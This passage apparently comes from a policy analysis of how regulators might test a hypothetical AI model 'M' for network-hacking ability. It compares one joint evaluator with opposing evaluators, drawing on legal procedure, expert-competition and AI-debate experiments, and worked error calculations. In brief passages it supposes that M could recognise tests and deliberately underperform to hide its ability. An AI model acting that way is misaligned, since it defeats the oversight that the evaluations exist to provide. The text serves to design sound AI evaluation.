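The reassurance is limited because the judge in the model receives the good evidence but can still misjudge it, and because evidence about M is available only when someone spends enough on elicitation to produce it.

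Producing misleading evidence is also much easier for an evaluator who wants M to fail. An opposing evaluator who claims that M took over the practice network must hand over the steps, and the developer's engineers can rerun them and disprove a false claim within days. An evaluator who wants M to fail can simply set a low token limit or use a clumsy harness, and every recorded failure will be genuine. The regulator could correct for this by giving little weight to failures unless the evaluator shows how much effort went into avoiding them.

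### Telling a good rebuttal from a bad one

Opposing experts can read the same evidence differently, even when all of it is available to both. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) analyses a court that must choose between two such readings. Each reading has a likelihood, the probability of seeing the evidence if that reading is true. If the court ranks likelihoods perfectly, a side that exaggerates loses to an opponent whose reading has a higher likelihood. Both sides therefore propose the reading with the highest likelihood, and the court decides as well as a neutral expert would.

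A court that makes mistakes changes the incentives. In the formula that Froeb and colleagues use, side P wins with probability

L_P^λ / (L_P^λ + L_D^λ)

where L_P and L_D are the likelihoods of the two sides' readings and λ measures the court's skill. At λ = 0, the court is tossing a coin. At λ = 1, a reading that fits the evidence twice as well is twice as likely to win. The larger λ is, the closer the court comes to perfection. At any ordinary level of skill, an exaggerated reading sometimes wins, and it pays more when it does, so both sides exaggerate.

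A simplified example using M illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose both evaluators accept that M took over the practice network in 2 of 20 attempts but dispute its true success rate, for which the best-supported figure is 10%. At λ = 1, the developer's evaluator does best by claiming about 5.5%, and the opposing evaluator by claiming about 19.5%. The regulator believes the higher figure about 41% of the time, so the rate it adopts averages about 11.3%.

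The higher claim is further from the best-supported figure and fits the evidence less well, yet it pulls the average up. Froeb and colleagues found this bias towards the more extreme, less likely claim whenever the likelihood is lopsided. It is lopsided here because a success rate can't go below zero, which leaves the developer's evaluator little room to push its estimate down. The bias depends on the evidence, not on who is right, and would have favoured the developer if M had succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts.

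The average is 11.3%, but in each decision the regulator would adopt one of the two claims, either about half or about double the best-supported rate. More testing brings the claims closer together. With 20 successes in 200 attempts, the best claims move to about 8% and 12%, and the average falls to 10.1%. A more skilled regulator would have a similar effect.

The two mathematical models are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. In *Dueling Experts*, competition brings out evidence, and Froeb and colleagues note that economists studying this stage have found competition important. Their own results concern the later stage, when everyone has the evidence and the court has to interpret it. A regulator could therefore let opposing evaluators compete to find attacks on M and ask a neutral expert to interpret the results. Neither model replaces laboratory experiments on how people decide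 after hearing one expert or two.

### Joint statements and concurrent evidence

Courts have developed ways to keep opposing experts while limiting the damage from allegiance and exaggeration. Under rule 35.12 of the English Civil Procedure Rules, a court can order the experts to discuss the issues and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. Nobody may refer to the discussion at trial unless the parties agree, so an expert can concede a point there without a lawyer quoting it later. An agreement between the experts does not bind the parties unless they accept it.

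In concurrent evidence, which lawyers nicknamed "hot-tubbing", the opposing experts testify together. Australian courts pioneered the method. An English judge using it usually takes one issue at a time, asks each expert for a view and invites the others to comment. The experts can question one another, and the lawyers can question them. A judge who doesn't know the field therefore hears another expert respond to each answer right away.

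For M, a joint statement might record that both evaluators accept 18 of the 20 attempts as failures. They disagree about one success because M used a password that someone had left in the practice network by mistake. They disagree about the other because the opposing evaluator allowed 100 million tokens, and the developer's evaluator thinks no criminal would spend so much. The regulator can order a new run with the password removed to settle the first dispute. The second is about attackers' budgets, which another test of M won't settle, so the regulator can hear the evaluators together on it.

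Opposing AI evaluators can often test the model again, which gives them an advantage over most court experts. For example, experts who disagree about how a patient was injured during an operation can't repeat it.

Joint statements have drawbacks too. Evaluators may trade concessions, or a small non-profit that needs the developer's cooperation may give way to a larger firm. Both evaluators may also share a mistaken assumption, and a regulator is unlikely to question a point that opponents agree on. Murrie's experiment doesn't show whether a meeting would have narrowed the gap between the two groups.

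Agreeing on the test in advance prevents some of the drift that a later meeting can only expose. If M's evaluators settle how to score cheating before the first run, neither can pick the rule that helps its side after seeing the results. But negotiating every detail would bring back the compromises of joint instruction, such as a token limit that matches no real attacker. The evaluators could instead agree on the network, the scoring and the evidence required for a success, and each use the strongest harness it can build.

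## One evaluator or two: experiments and a worked comparison

Experiments can help show whether two opposing evaluators would judge M more accurately than one joint evaluator. Unlike courts, experimenters can stage a dispute whose answer they already know and count how often people reach that answer under each procedure. They have done this with mock legal disputes, school maths problems and science fiction stories. None of the participants evaluated AI models, so the results apply to M only by analogy.

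### Who knows the decisive fact

In 1972, the psychologist John Thibaut and his colleagues had either one person or two opposing people present the facts of a case. When two people presented them, the decision-makers' initial bias had less effect on their final decisions. A regulator who already expects M to be safe might therefore benefit from hearing someone argue that it isn't. But the experiment didn't test how well people find facts, which is the harder task with M.

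Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) studied how facts come out in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*. A referee had to decide between "Mr. Right", who should win, and "Mr. Wrong", who should lose because of a hidden fact that discredited his case. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled which facts came out, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the investigation and the parties were only witnesses.

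The inquisitorial version revealed hidden facts more often and led to more accurate decisions when only Mr. Wrong knew the discrediting fact. The adversarial version did better on both measures when Mr. Right had a clue about what Mr. Wrong was hiding.

M's developer would be in Mr. Wrong's position if its engineers had privately seen M take over a network. An opposing evaluator who didn't know how it happened would have to search without a lead, while one who had seen an odd entry in a test log would know where to look. Redaction removes such clues. A regulator that sets up a contest but lets the developer withhold the evidence recreates the conditions in which the adversarial procedure did worse. However, Block's inquisitorial referee isn't quite a joint evaluator, because the referee both investigated and decided, whereas a joint evaluator only reports.

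In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) found that when the decisive fact stayed hidden, adversarial referees were more inclined than inquisitorial ones to divide the money equally. An equal split may be tolerable in a dispute over money, but a regulator who compromised in the same way over M might order half the safeguards, which would be too many if M were harmless and too few if it could paralyse a hospital. Block and Parker's 2004 version adds that inquisitorial referees were more often right when the fact stayed hidden. This contradicted a theory by the economist Hyun Song Shin, which predicted that the adversarial procedure would be more accurate when one side was better informed.

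*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares the two procedures mathematically. In its model, an adversarial decision rests on the most favourable evidence each side can produce, while a neutral investigator averages all the evidence. Neither method is always better. Suppose evaluators run M ten times and score how far it gets into the practice network, from 0 to 100. Nine scores lie between 10 and 20 and average 15, and one is 90. The neutral average is 22.5, but the adversarial estimate, midway between the lowest and highest scores, is about 50. If M scored 90 because someone had left a password exposed by mistake, the average is the better guide. If a determined attacker could repeat that run, the average hides the most important result. A claim about the limit of what M can do depends on its best genuine run, so a regulator should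 be wary of any evaluator, joint or not, who reports only averages.

### Competing experts and a judge who cannot check

In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested whether competition makes experts honest and helps the people who listen to them. They recruited 324 students at a large American public university to answer maths problems from the SAT, a college entrance test. Each problem had two possible answers and a 60-second time limit. Students gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and they could leave a problem blank.

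For each problem, the experimenters picked two students at random as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly, and the other earned 50 cents for every listener who answered wrongly. Both could lie. The listeners knew that the experts' interests were opposed but not which expert was on their side. A control group solved the problems without experts.

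The experimenters then changed the rules. In some sessions, experts paid a fine for every lie. In others, the experimenters checked statements either always or half the time, and replaced lies with the right answer before the listeners heard them. Some of these checks also carried a fine. In further sessions, the experts gave reasons and answered each other over up to three turns, and the listeners read the transcript. The table gives the main results in percentage points.

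| Condition | Change in experts' truth-telling, compared with competition alone | Change in listeners' correct answers, compared with no experts |
|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | – | +14 (not significant) |
| $1 fine for every lie | +41 | +51 |
| $15 fine for every lie | +44 | +56 |
| Checks half the time, no fine | +5 (not significant) | +23 |
| Checks half the time, $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 |
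| Checks every time, no fine | +22 (not significant) | +54 |
| Checks every time, $1 fine if caught | +46 | +58 |
| Experts exchange reasons for free | −11 (not significant) | +44 |

According to the paper's abstract, competition alone helped listeners, but the detailed results are less clear. The estimated gain was 14 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero, and listeners did not earn significantly more money. Almost all the benefit came from problems on which both experts told the truth, where listeners were 37 points more likely to answer correctly. Listeners seem to have assumed that competing experts who agreed must be right, which was a good rule because both experts lied about the same problem only twice.

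The rule worked because both experts had seen the answer and one of them gained by revealing it. Opposing evaluators of M would have to find the answer themselves, so they might agree because both had missed the same attack.

Experts told the truth about as often under a $1 fine as under a $15 fine, even though a dishonest expert could typically win $5.50 from a problem. Checking half the statements without a fine barely affected their honesty. This suggests that regulators' checks on evaluators need to carry a consequence, as in the second year of the Gujarat experiment, when auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

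Exchanging reasons helped listeners in a different way. The expert who wanted listeners to fail lied every time, so the experts always contradicted each other, but listeners still did much better than the control group because they could use the reasons to work out which answer was right. A regulator's staff could likewise examine a log of what M tried and the opposing evaluator's explanation of why M failed, whereas they could not check a bare report that M is "below the threshold".

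The experiment had no neutral expert to compare with the two opponents. The nearest evidence is an earlier experiment by Boudreau, which the 2008 paper cites. It used a single expert whose statements the experimenter always checked, with a $2 fine for lying. Listeners answered only 83% of the problems correctly, although the expert's answer was always right by the time it reached them. A trustworthy joint evaluator would likewise be of limited use to a regulator who didn't believe it.

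Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, used the same design to ask who benefits from competing experts. They compared students by SAT maths score (450 to 800). Competing experts alone did not help weaker students catch up with stronger ones. A strong student could partly solve the problem and so work out who was lying, but a weak student who heard "a" from one expert and "b" from the other could not tell which was right. Fines, checks or an exchange of reasons closed the gap between weak and strong students, but did not consistently close the one between easy and difficult problems.

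Many regulators will have few staff who could answer a question as hard as whether M can take over a company network. These regulators would resemble the weaker students, who needed more than two conflicting conclusions. The comparison isn't exact, since the students had a minute to decide and 50 cents at stake, while a regulator would have weeks and could hire an adviser. The experimenters also chose new experts for each problem to stop them building reputations. AI evaluators are few and work on one model after another, so fear of losing their reputations might keep them more honest than these experts were.

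### Two debaters against one consultant

In 2018, AI researchers proposed training AI systems to debate each other before a human judge, because people may be unable to check the answers of systems that know more than they do. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with people in place of the AI systems. Nineteen employees of New York University took part, including twelve undergraduates from its debating team and six members of the research team.

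The participants worked on difficult comprehension questions about science fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge had not. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one, and the researchers assigned one debater to each. In every turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software marked genuine quotations, so the judge could trust them without trusting anything else the debaters wrote. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and chose when to stop. The judge lost a small part of the score for each extra round.

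For comparison, the researchers paired other judges with a single "consultant" who had read the story. They assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The consultant had twice as much space per turn as a debater, so that judges would see the same amount of text per round. The researchers also ran both versions with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in place of the human experts, but kept the judges human.

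| Arrangement | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| One human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Two AI debaters | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| One AI consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

Judges were more accurate after human debates than after sessions with a human consultant, and the researchers estimated that a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Debates were also shorter, and debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for consultants. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key.

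This is weaker evidence for hiring two opposing evaluators than it appears, because the consultant was designed as a worst case, an expert who must argue for a falsehood half the time. The consultant therefore resembles an evaluator captured by one side, such as a firm that M's developer hires for its mild findings. A joint evaluator who tries to tell the truth would be a much stronger alternative to two opposing evaluators.

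The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much stronger. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right in about 60% of those sessions. If half the consultants argued for each answer, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones to reach 74% overall. That is slightly better than the 84% for debate. If h is the share of consultants who argue for the truth, one consultant does as well as two debaters when

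0.88h + 0.60(1 − h) = 0.84

which gives h of about 0.86. On these figures, a single evaluator beats a contest only if it argues for the truth more than about six times in seven. This is only a sketch, because it rests on about 50 sessions of each kind and because the judges knew the consultant might be lying. Judges who expected honesty would believe an honest consultant more readily, and a mistaken one too.

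In 52% of the judges' wrong decisions after a session with a consultant, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest expert. Debate largely removed that problem but created others. In 46% of the wrong decisions after debates, the honest debater had not used important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. A contest between evaluators may therefore fail, even when the evidence is available, if the evaluator who is right about M is poorly prepared or the regulator closes the hearing too soon.

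Judges were also too confident. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time. A regulator could be similarly overconfident after a persuasive hearing about M.

With GPT-4 as the expert, judges did no better with two debaters than with one consultant. The AI debaters often repeated quotations they had already used, and judges rated them worse than human debaters at answering their opponents. Judges also did better when the AI consultant was lying (87%) than when it was honest (74%), apparently because it lied clumsily. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would do as debaters. Michael and colleagues expected an opponent to become more useful as models got better at misleading people.

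Debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in earlier work that Michael and colleagues describe, which used the same collection of stories. Those judges could read the story for 90 seconds, and each debater could reply at most once. In another experiment, on counterintuitive physics questions, dishonest debaters made long arguments with many steps. Both sides knew that an argument was wrong, but neither could confidently identify the faulty step. Michael and colleagues saw little of this, perhaps because a short quotation can settle a question about a story. A dispute over M might depend on thousands of lines of logs, where a weak argument is much easier to hide.

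### A worked comparison of misses and false alarms

In both Boudreau's and Michael's experiments, the experts had access to the right answer, and the experiments tested whether the judge would learn it. An evaluator of M has to find the answer and may fail. A simple calculation, with all figures assumed for illustration, shows when a second evaluator makes a miss less likely.

Suppose that M is above the threshold and that the regulator has a fixed budget. It can pay for one thorough evaluation, which has a 20% chance of missing M's hacking ability. Or it can split the money between two weaker evaluators, who each have a 30% chance of missing it. The regulator will treat M as dangerous if either of them finds the ability, so the pair fails only when both miss. The chance of that is

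m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is each evaluator's chance of a miss and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, one evaluator's miss tells the regulator nothing about the other's. If ρ is 1, they always miss together. With m at 0.3 and independent errors, both miss 9% of the time, less than half the rate for the single evaluator. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 19.5%, and the advantage almost disappears. Above a correlation of about 0.52, the single evaluator misses less often than the pair. A correlation of 0.5 means that when one evaluator has missed M's ability, the other has also missed it 65% of the time.

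The pair also raises more false alarms. Suppose M is below the threshold and any one evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting otherwise. At least one of the two will do so 19% of the time if their errors are independent and 14.5% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

The regulator could instead hold a hearing whenever the two evaluators disagree. The next table assumes that the regulator settles these disputes correctly 84% of the time, the rate at which Michael's judges chose the right answer after human debates. That rate may not apply to disputes about AI models.

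| Arrangement | Misses, if M is above the threshold | False alarms, if M is below it |
|---|---|---|
| One thorough evaluator | 20% | 10% |
| Two weaker evaluators, independent errors, either finding counts | 9% | 19% |
| Two weaker evaluators, correlation 0.5, either finding counts | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Two weaker evaluators, independent errors, regulator settles disagreements | 15.7% | 3.9% |
| Two weaker evaluators, correlation 0.5, regulator settles disagreements | 22.9% | 6.9% |

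If the evaluators' errors are independent, a hearing makes the pair better than the single evaluator on both kinds of error. At a correlation of 0.5, the hearing still reduces false alarms, but misses are more common than with one thorough evaluator. When both evaluators miss the ability, they agree, so the regulator never holds a hearing.

The 84% is probably too low for some disputes. If one evaluator has a working attack on the practice network, the regulator can ask for it to be repeated and settle the dispute almost every time. Misses would then drop close to the 9% or 19.5% in the rows where either finding counts. False alarms are harder to settle this way, since an attack that fails when repeated might still succeed on the next attempt.

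Suppose 100 models are evaluated and 10 of them are above the threshold. The single evaluator would miss 2 of the 10 and raise 9 false alarms among the other 90. If a model is flagged when either evaluator finds it above the threshold, two evaluators with independent errors would miss about 1 and raise 17 false alarms. At a correlation of 0.5, they would still miss about 2 and would raise 13 false alarms. The regulator would then be paying for a second evaluation that adds four false alarms and barely improves safety.

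The calculation assumes a fixed budget, so each of the two evaluators is weaker than a single one would be. If the regulator could pay for two thorough evaluations, each with a 20% chance of a miss, both would miss 12% of the time at a correlation of 0.5. A second evaluator is therefore worth having when the regulator can afford it without weakening the first.

### Why AI evaluators make the same mistakes

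The correlation between evaluators' errors thus matters as much as how good each evaluator is. The figure of 0.5 is assumed, not measured, but evaluators of M have several reasons to make correlated errors even if they never communicate.

The two evaluators may use the same tasks. If both test M on public hacking challenges, they will both miss a skill that those challenges don't require. If M saw the challenges in training, both may raise the same false alarm. Opposing evaluators might also agree in advance on one practice network to keep their disputes manageable, and any flaw in that network would then affect both results.

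The two evaluators may use similar tools. Anthropic and ARC Prize worked separately and for different purposes, yet each tested OpenAI's models with a harness that discarded the models' private reasoning. If each evaluator wrote a simple harness for M, both could easily make that mistake. They might also use the same AI model to mark answers or search logs, and it would then miss the same evidence for both.

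The developer usually controls access, so it can impose the same limits on both evaluators. If M's developer supplies only a version trained to refuse hacking requests and allows four days of testing, both evaluators will see the same refusals and run out of time. Both may also take the developer's advice on how to prompt M. The regulator might then take their matching reports as confirmation, even though the developer's choices made them match.

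Evaluators may also have similar training and backgrounds, because few people can test the most capable models and many of them have worked together or learned the same methods. Two evaluators from the same community might both miss an attack that a former burglar or bank investigator would try first.

M's behaviour could make the evaluators' errors correlate. If M recognises tests and holds back, it may do so with every evaluator whose tests look artificial. Hiring more evaluators won't help unless some of them use tests that M can't tell from real work.

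Opposing interests weaken some of these links. An evaluator with a bonus for finding a working attack has a reason to reject the developer's harness, buy more tokens and try unusual methods. But the allegiance effect that Murrie and colleagues found among forensic experts means that an evaluator paid to find danger may see it where there is none. Motive won't help if neither evaluator has access to a particular version of the model. A regulator that wants independent errors should spend part of its budget making the evaluations different. It could choose evaluators with different backgrounds, have each build its own harness, and keep their results apart until both have reported.

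### What a direct test would require

A direct test would need models whose abilities the organisers knew. They could train some models to have a hacking skill, hidden so that only skilled elicitation would reveal it, and leave the skill out of otherwise similar models. They would then assign the models at random to a jointly instructed evaluator, to two opposing evaluators with the same total budget, or to one evaluator chosen by the developer. People acting as regulators would read the reports, hold a hearing where the procedure allowed one, and decide whether each model was above the threshold. The organisers could then count misses and false alarms under each arrangement.

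The experiments by Block, by Boudreau and McCubbins, and by Michael and colleagues each supply part of this design, but none tested AI evaluators. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of each other's models in 2025 involved real AI evaluators, but nobody knew the right answers in advance, and neither company compared its results with those of a joint evaluator on the same budget.

Such a test would be expensive. The organisers would need about 160 models with a hidden skill under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of showing that a miss rate of 9% is better than one of 20%. If evaluators' errors correlate at 0.5, the miss rates to compare would be 19.5% and 20%, and the test would need about 100,000 such models under each arrangement, which is unrealistic.

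Measuring the correlation itself would be cheaper. The organisers could give 50 models with hidden skills to two evaluators who work separately, and count how often both miss. Two evaluators who each miss 30% of the models should both miss about 5 of the 50 if their errors are independent, and about 10 if the correlation is 0.5. Repeating the test with evaluators who use different harnesses or have different access would show which differences reduce the overlap and are therefore worth paying for.

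## Cross-examination under a cost limit

A regulator that can't afford a second evaluation of M can still question the evaluator who did the first one. Cross-examination is oral or written questioning that aims to expose weaknesses in a finding. It costs much less than testing M again, but it still uses money, time and access to the model, which together make up the challenge budget. That budget will rarely cover a whole report, so the regulator has to choose what to ask about.

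### What questions can expose

Suppose an evaluator reports that M failed all twenty attacks on the practice network and is therefore below the threshold. The table lists four faults that could have produced this finding.

| Possible fault | What the regulator could ask | What would confirm the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed instructions | What did the developer ask for, including in calls and meetings? | The contract, emails and notes of calls |
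| Weak elicitation | Which version of M, harness and token limit did you use, and was M still improving at the limit? | Settings files and scores at several limits |
| Selective runs | How many attacks did you start, and what happened to those that you left out? | Complete logs showing when each run began |
| Scoring choices | When did you write the scoring rule, and what would another rule have shown? | A dated copy of the rule and a fresh scoring of the same runs |

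These questions work because the regulator can check the answers against the evaluator's records. If the logs show 26 attacks but the evaluator reported 20, the regulator can ask about the other six. One question about scoring can also matter a great deal, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show.

English courts require experts to disclose some of this information. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, experts must state the substance of their instructions, and a Ministry practice direction also requires them to say who carried out each test and whether they supervised it. Under these rules, M's evaluator would have to disclose that the developer's engineers had run some of the attacks.

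Hidden instructions are harder to expose. Nobody may cross-examine an expert about instructions unless the party that gave them consents or the court finds reasonable grounds to think that the expert's summary of them is inaccurate or incomplete. Without that consent, the regulator would need some evidence of a hidden instruction before it could ask about one. It could avoid this by requiring the developer and the evaluator to copy it into all their correspondence from the start.

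Cross-examination can't reveal what the evaluator doesn't know. If nobody tried the attack that would have worked, an honest evaluator can answer every question well while M's ability stays hidden. The same is true if M recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, or if the developer supplied the wrong version without telling the evaluator.

Questioning can also discredit a sound finding. The legal scholar John Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but admitted that a lawyer can use it to make the truth look false. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) quote both remarks and note that there is little empirical evidence on how well cross-examination works.

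### Written questions and the duty to challenge

In English civil cases, the cheapest way to challenge an expert's evidence is to put written questions under rule 35.6. The rule covers an opponent's expert as well as a joint one. The court or the other party may agree to relax its usual limits, such as the 28-day deadline. According to the law firm Stewarts, the rule-makers later required questions to be proportionate, to discourage long and complex lists.

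Whoever instructed the expert pays for the answers, at least at first, so a party with little money can make an opponent's expert explain a weak point for only the cost of writing the question. If the expert doesn't answer, the court may stop the opponent from relying on that expert's evidence or from recovering the expert's fees. Rule 35.6 provides no such penalty when a joint expert fails to answer.

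A few good questions to an expert can end a case. The barrister Kinsey (2021), in *Civil Procedure Rules*, describes a man who claimed he was injured in a road accident while riding a bus. The defendant's questions to the man's own medical expert left the claim with no real prospect of success and led to an allegation of dishonesty, and the man dropped the case.

Oral questioning of a joint expert is much rarer. In *Peet v Mid-Kent Healthcare NHS Trust*, a child born with severe disabilities sought compensation, and the court had ordered the parties to jointly instruct seven non-medical experts on the amount. In November 2001, the Court of Appeal held that a joint expert's report should normally be the evidence on the issues it covers, without cross-examination to add to it or test it. Courts should restrict any questioning they allow as far as possible, even when large sums are at stake,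 as Law Gazette's *Medical negligence* records.

The judges were concerned that contested hearings over non-medical experts would be disproportionate, adding cost and delay and putting more stress on the claimant, according to Litigation Letter's *Joint Single Experts*. The White Book, a standard guide to civil procedure, had suggested that both parties could cross-examine a joint expert with some restraint. The court thought this might suit some cases but should not be the general rule. Expert Evidence's *MP v Mid Kent Healthcare NHS Trust* explains that *Peet* still allowed the parties to test a joint expert together.

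The court accepted that medical evidence is harder to limit, because experts may disagree about the right treatment. By analogy, the *Peet* approach suits routine questions about M but doesn't allow enough testing of a finding about the most that M can do. The practice direction warns that questions to a joint expert may not settle every issue that needs testing.

A party that stays silent can lose the right to object later. In 2023, the Supreme Court decided the case of Mr Griffiths, who had fallen seriously ill on an all-inclusive holiday in Turkey and sued the travel company TUI. His expert, Professor Pennington, concluded that the hotel's food and drink were the likely cause. TUI did not call its own expert on the cause or cross-examine Pennington, but it argued in its closing submissions that his report was incomplete and had not ruled out other explanations. The trial judge agreed and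 dismissed the claim. The High Court reversed her decision, and the Court of Appeal restored it.

In *TUI UK Ltd v Griffiths* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Griffiths. According to the court's press summary, a party that wants a judge to reject an opposing witness's evidence on an important point must normally challenge it in cross-examination. This lets the witness explain the evidence or defend their professional reputation, and it helps the judge assess the evidence.

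The court listed exceptions, including assertions without reasoning and obvious mistakes in the report. A party may also skip cross-examination if the expert has already had a fair chance to respond, for instance if the expert received written questions and did not answer them satisfactorily. TUI had sent written questions, but they did not focus on the faults it later alleged.

A focused written question can satisfy the reasoning in both *TUI*, which concerned one side's expert, and *Peet*, which concerned joint experts. M's regulator could ask the joint evaluator whether M was still improving when the tokens ran out. If the evaluator answered evasively, the regulator could fairly reject the finding without a hearing. But it would be unfair to ask only about tokens and then reject the finding because of the scoring rule. Falcon Chambers' *Griffiths v TUI UK Ltd* quotes the Supreme Court's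 remark that a focused cross-examination "need not be long".

The duty to challenge suits a court better than a regulator. TUI itself suffered the consequences of its failure to challenge, but if M's regulator had to accept a weak report because its staff asked the wrong questions, the hospital's patients would suffer. A regulator that notices a fault late should put it to the evaluator and wait for the answer before deciding.

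### Eight checks out of forty

Suppose the evaluator's report on M makes 40 claims that the regulator could check, such as how many tokens each attack used or whether an expert confirmed that a failure was genuine. Two of the claims are materially wrong, meaning that correcting them could change the finding. The regulator doesn't know which ones and can afford to check only eight.

If the regulator picks the eight claims at random, the chance that both wrong claims are among the 32 it doesn't check is 32/40 × 31/39, or about 64%. It therefore finds at least one error only 36% of the time, and both less than 4% of the time. With 20 checks, it finds at least one 76% of the time.

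| Claims checked at random | Chance of finding at least one error | Chance of finding both | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain from shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 1% | 5.2 |
| 8 | 36% | 4% | 2.75 |
| 12 | 52% | 8% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 76% | 24% | 1.3 |
| 30 | 94% | 56% | 1.1 |

These figures, like the others in this example, are illustrative. They are based on the assumption that checking a wrong claim always reveals the error. If a check reveals it only 70% of the time, the chance of finding an error with eight checks falls from 36% to 26%.

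The regulator can do much better if it has a good idea which claims are doubtful. Suppose an adviser shortlists the ten that seem most doubtful, perhaps because they rest on the developer's word or concern runs that the evaluator excluded. The regulator could use all eight checks on the shortlist, or use six there and two on claims picked at random from the other 30.

| Chance that each error is on the shortlist | All eight checks on the shortlist | Six on the shortlist, two elsewhere |
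|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 23% |
| 25% (no better than chance) | 36% | 36% |
| 50% | 64% | 56% |
| 70% | 82% | 70% |
| 90% | 94% | 82% |

If the adviser catches each error 70% of the time, eight checks guided by the adviser are more effective than 20 random ones. So the regulator might first pay for an adviser who knows how evaluations of hacking ability go wrong. But an adviser with the wrong suspicions is worse than none, because they steer the checks away from the claims most likely to be wrong.

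A predictable shortlist also lets the evaluator slant the claims left off it. Eight checks on the shortlist would then find nothing, while two checks among the other 30 claims would still find an error 13% of the time. Making a few checks random lowers the chance of finding an error when the shortlist is good, but it means any claim might be checked.

### How large a penalty must be

Checking can also change what the evaluator writes in the first place. Shading means tilting a finding towards the client, for example by describing an attack that nearly worked as a clear failure. Suppose an evaluator gains G by shading, and the regulator detects the shading with probability p and imposes a penalty F. An evaluator that cares only about money will be honest if

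p × F > G

At a detection rate of 36%, the penalty F must be about 2.75 times the evaluator's gain G. If the evaluator would win a further contract worth £200,000 by reporting a mild finding, the penalty must be about £550,000. With 20 checks, a penalty of about £265,000 would be enough.

A small non-profit could not pay £550,000, so a larger fine would not deter it any further. The regulator could instead suspend the evaluator from future work, and evaluators with the most business would lose the most income. The regulator could also raise the detection rate.

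People may need less deterrence than the formula implies. The experts in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment became much more truthful under a fine smaller than the gain from lying. But they had little at stake, and an evaluator with a large contract at stake might be more calculating.

Penalties can also harm honest evaluators. If the regulator fined every material error, an evaluator who made two innocent mistakes would face a 36% chance of losing £550,000, an expected loss of about £200,000. Many would refuse the work, and others would make vague claims that nobody can disprove, such as that M "showed limited capability". The regulator should therefore penalise only shading that it can show was deliberate or reckless. It should also require specific claims, with numbers and the conditions of each test.

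The formula covers only false claims, so it does not apply to an evaluator who sets a low token limit and reports it accurately, even if the result shows little about M.

### How questioning affects the search for evidence

The calculations so far treat the evidence as fixed, but people may search for less evidence when they expect cross-examination. Fluet and Lanzi study this with a mathematical model of a plaintiff who must prove a case, a defendant and an impartial arbitrator. Here the developer would be the plaintiff, since it has to show that M is below the threshold, and an opposing evaluator would be the defendant.

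Each side spends money looking for evidence, and spending more makes finding it more likely. The evidence always includes a suggestive fact, and sometimes a conclusive one. Either side can withhold evidence but not forge it. For example, the developer might find that M failed most attacks but succeeded in one, and report only the failures. The opposing side's lawyer then questions the developer's witness, hoping to persuade the arbitrator that the developer is hiding something. The questions are imperfect, so an honest witness sometimes looks dishonest.

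Fluet and Lanzi found that cross-examination alone does not make the arbitrator's decisions more accurate when the amount of evidence is held constant. It replaces errors that favour the plaintiff with errors that favour the defendant. The lawyer wants to win, and so asks questions that cast suspicion as widely as possible while still persuading the arbitrator. These questions catch some dishonest witnesses but also discredit honest ones, to the point where a bad answer leaves the arbitrator only just willing to rule against the witness.

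Both sides search less for evidence. The plaintiff gains less from finding evidence because questioning may discredit it. The defendant can attack the plaintiff's evidence instead of finding its own. Decisions are therefore less accurate than they would be without cross-examination.

Re-examination, in which the witness's own side asks further questions, undoes much of the damage from cross-examination. The re-examiner can ask the question that a cross-examiner avoids because it would let the witness explain a bad answer. In Fluet and Lanzi's numerical example, a coin toss would be right half the time and an arbitrator with all the evidence 85% of the time.

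| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest plaintiff discredited | Plaintiff caught withholding evidence | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 86% | 50% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and re-examination | 84% | 41% | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |

With re-examination, questioning discredits few honest plaintiffs but catches fewer dishonest ones, so the net gain over no questioning is only 0.6 percentage points. In a version of the example with a different kind of questioning, cross-examination with re-examination gives 76.0% correct decisions, slightly fewer than with no questioning. Fluet and Lanzi conclude that a procedure should either exclude cross-examination or pair it with re-examination or a substitute, such as questions from the judge.

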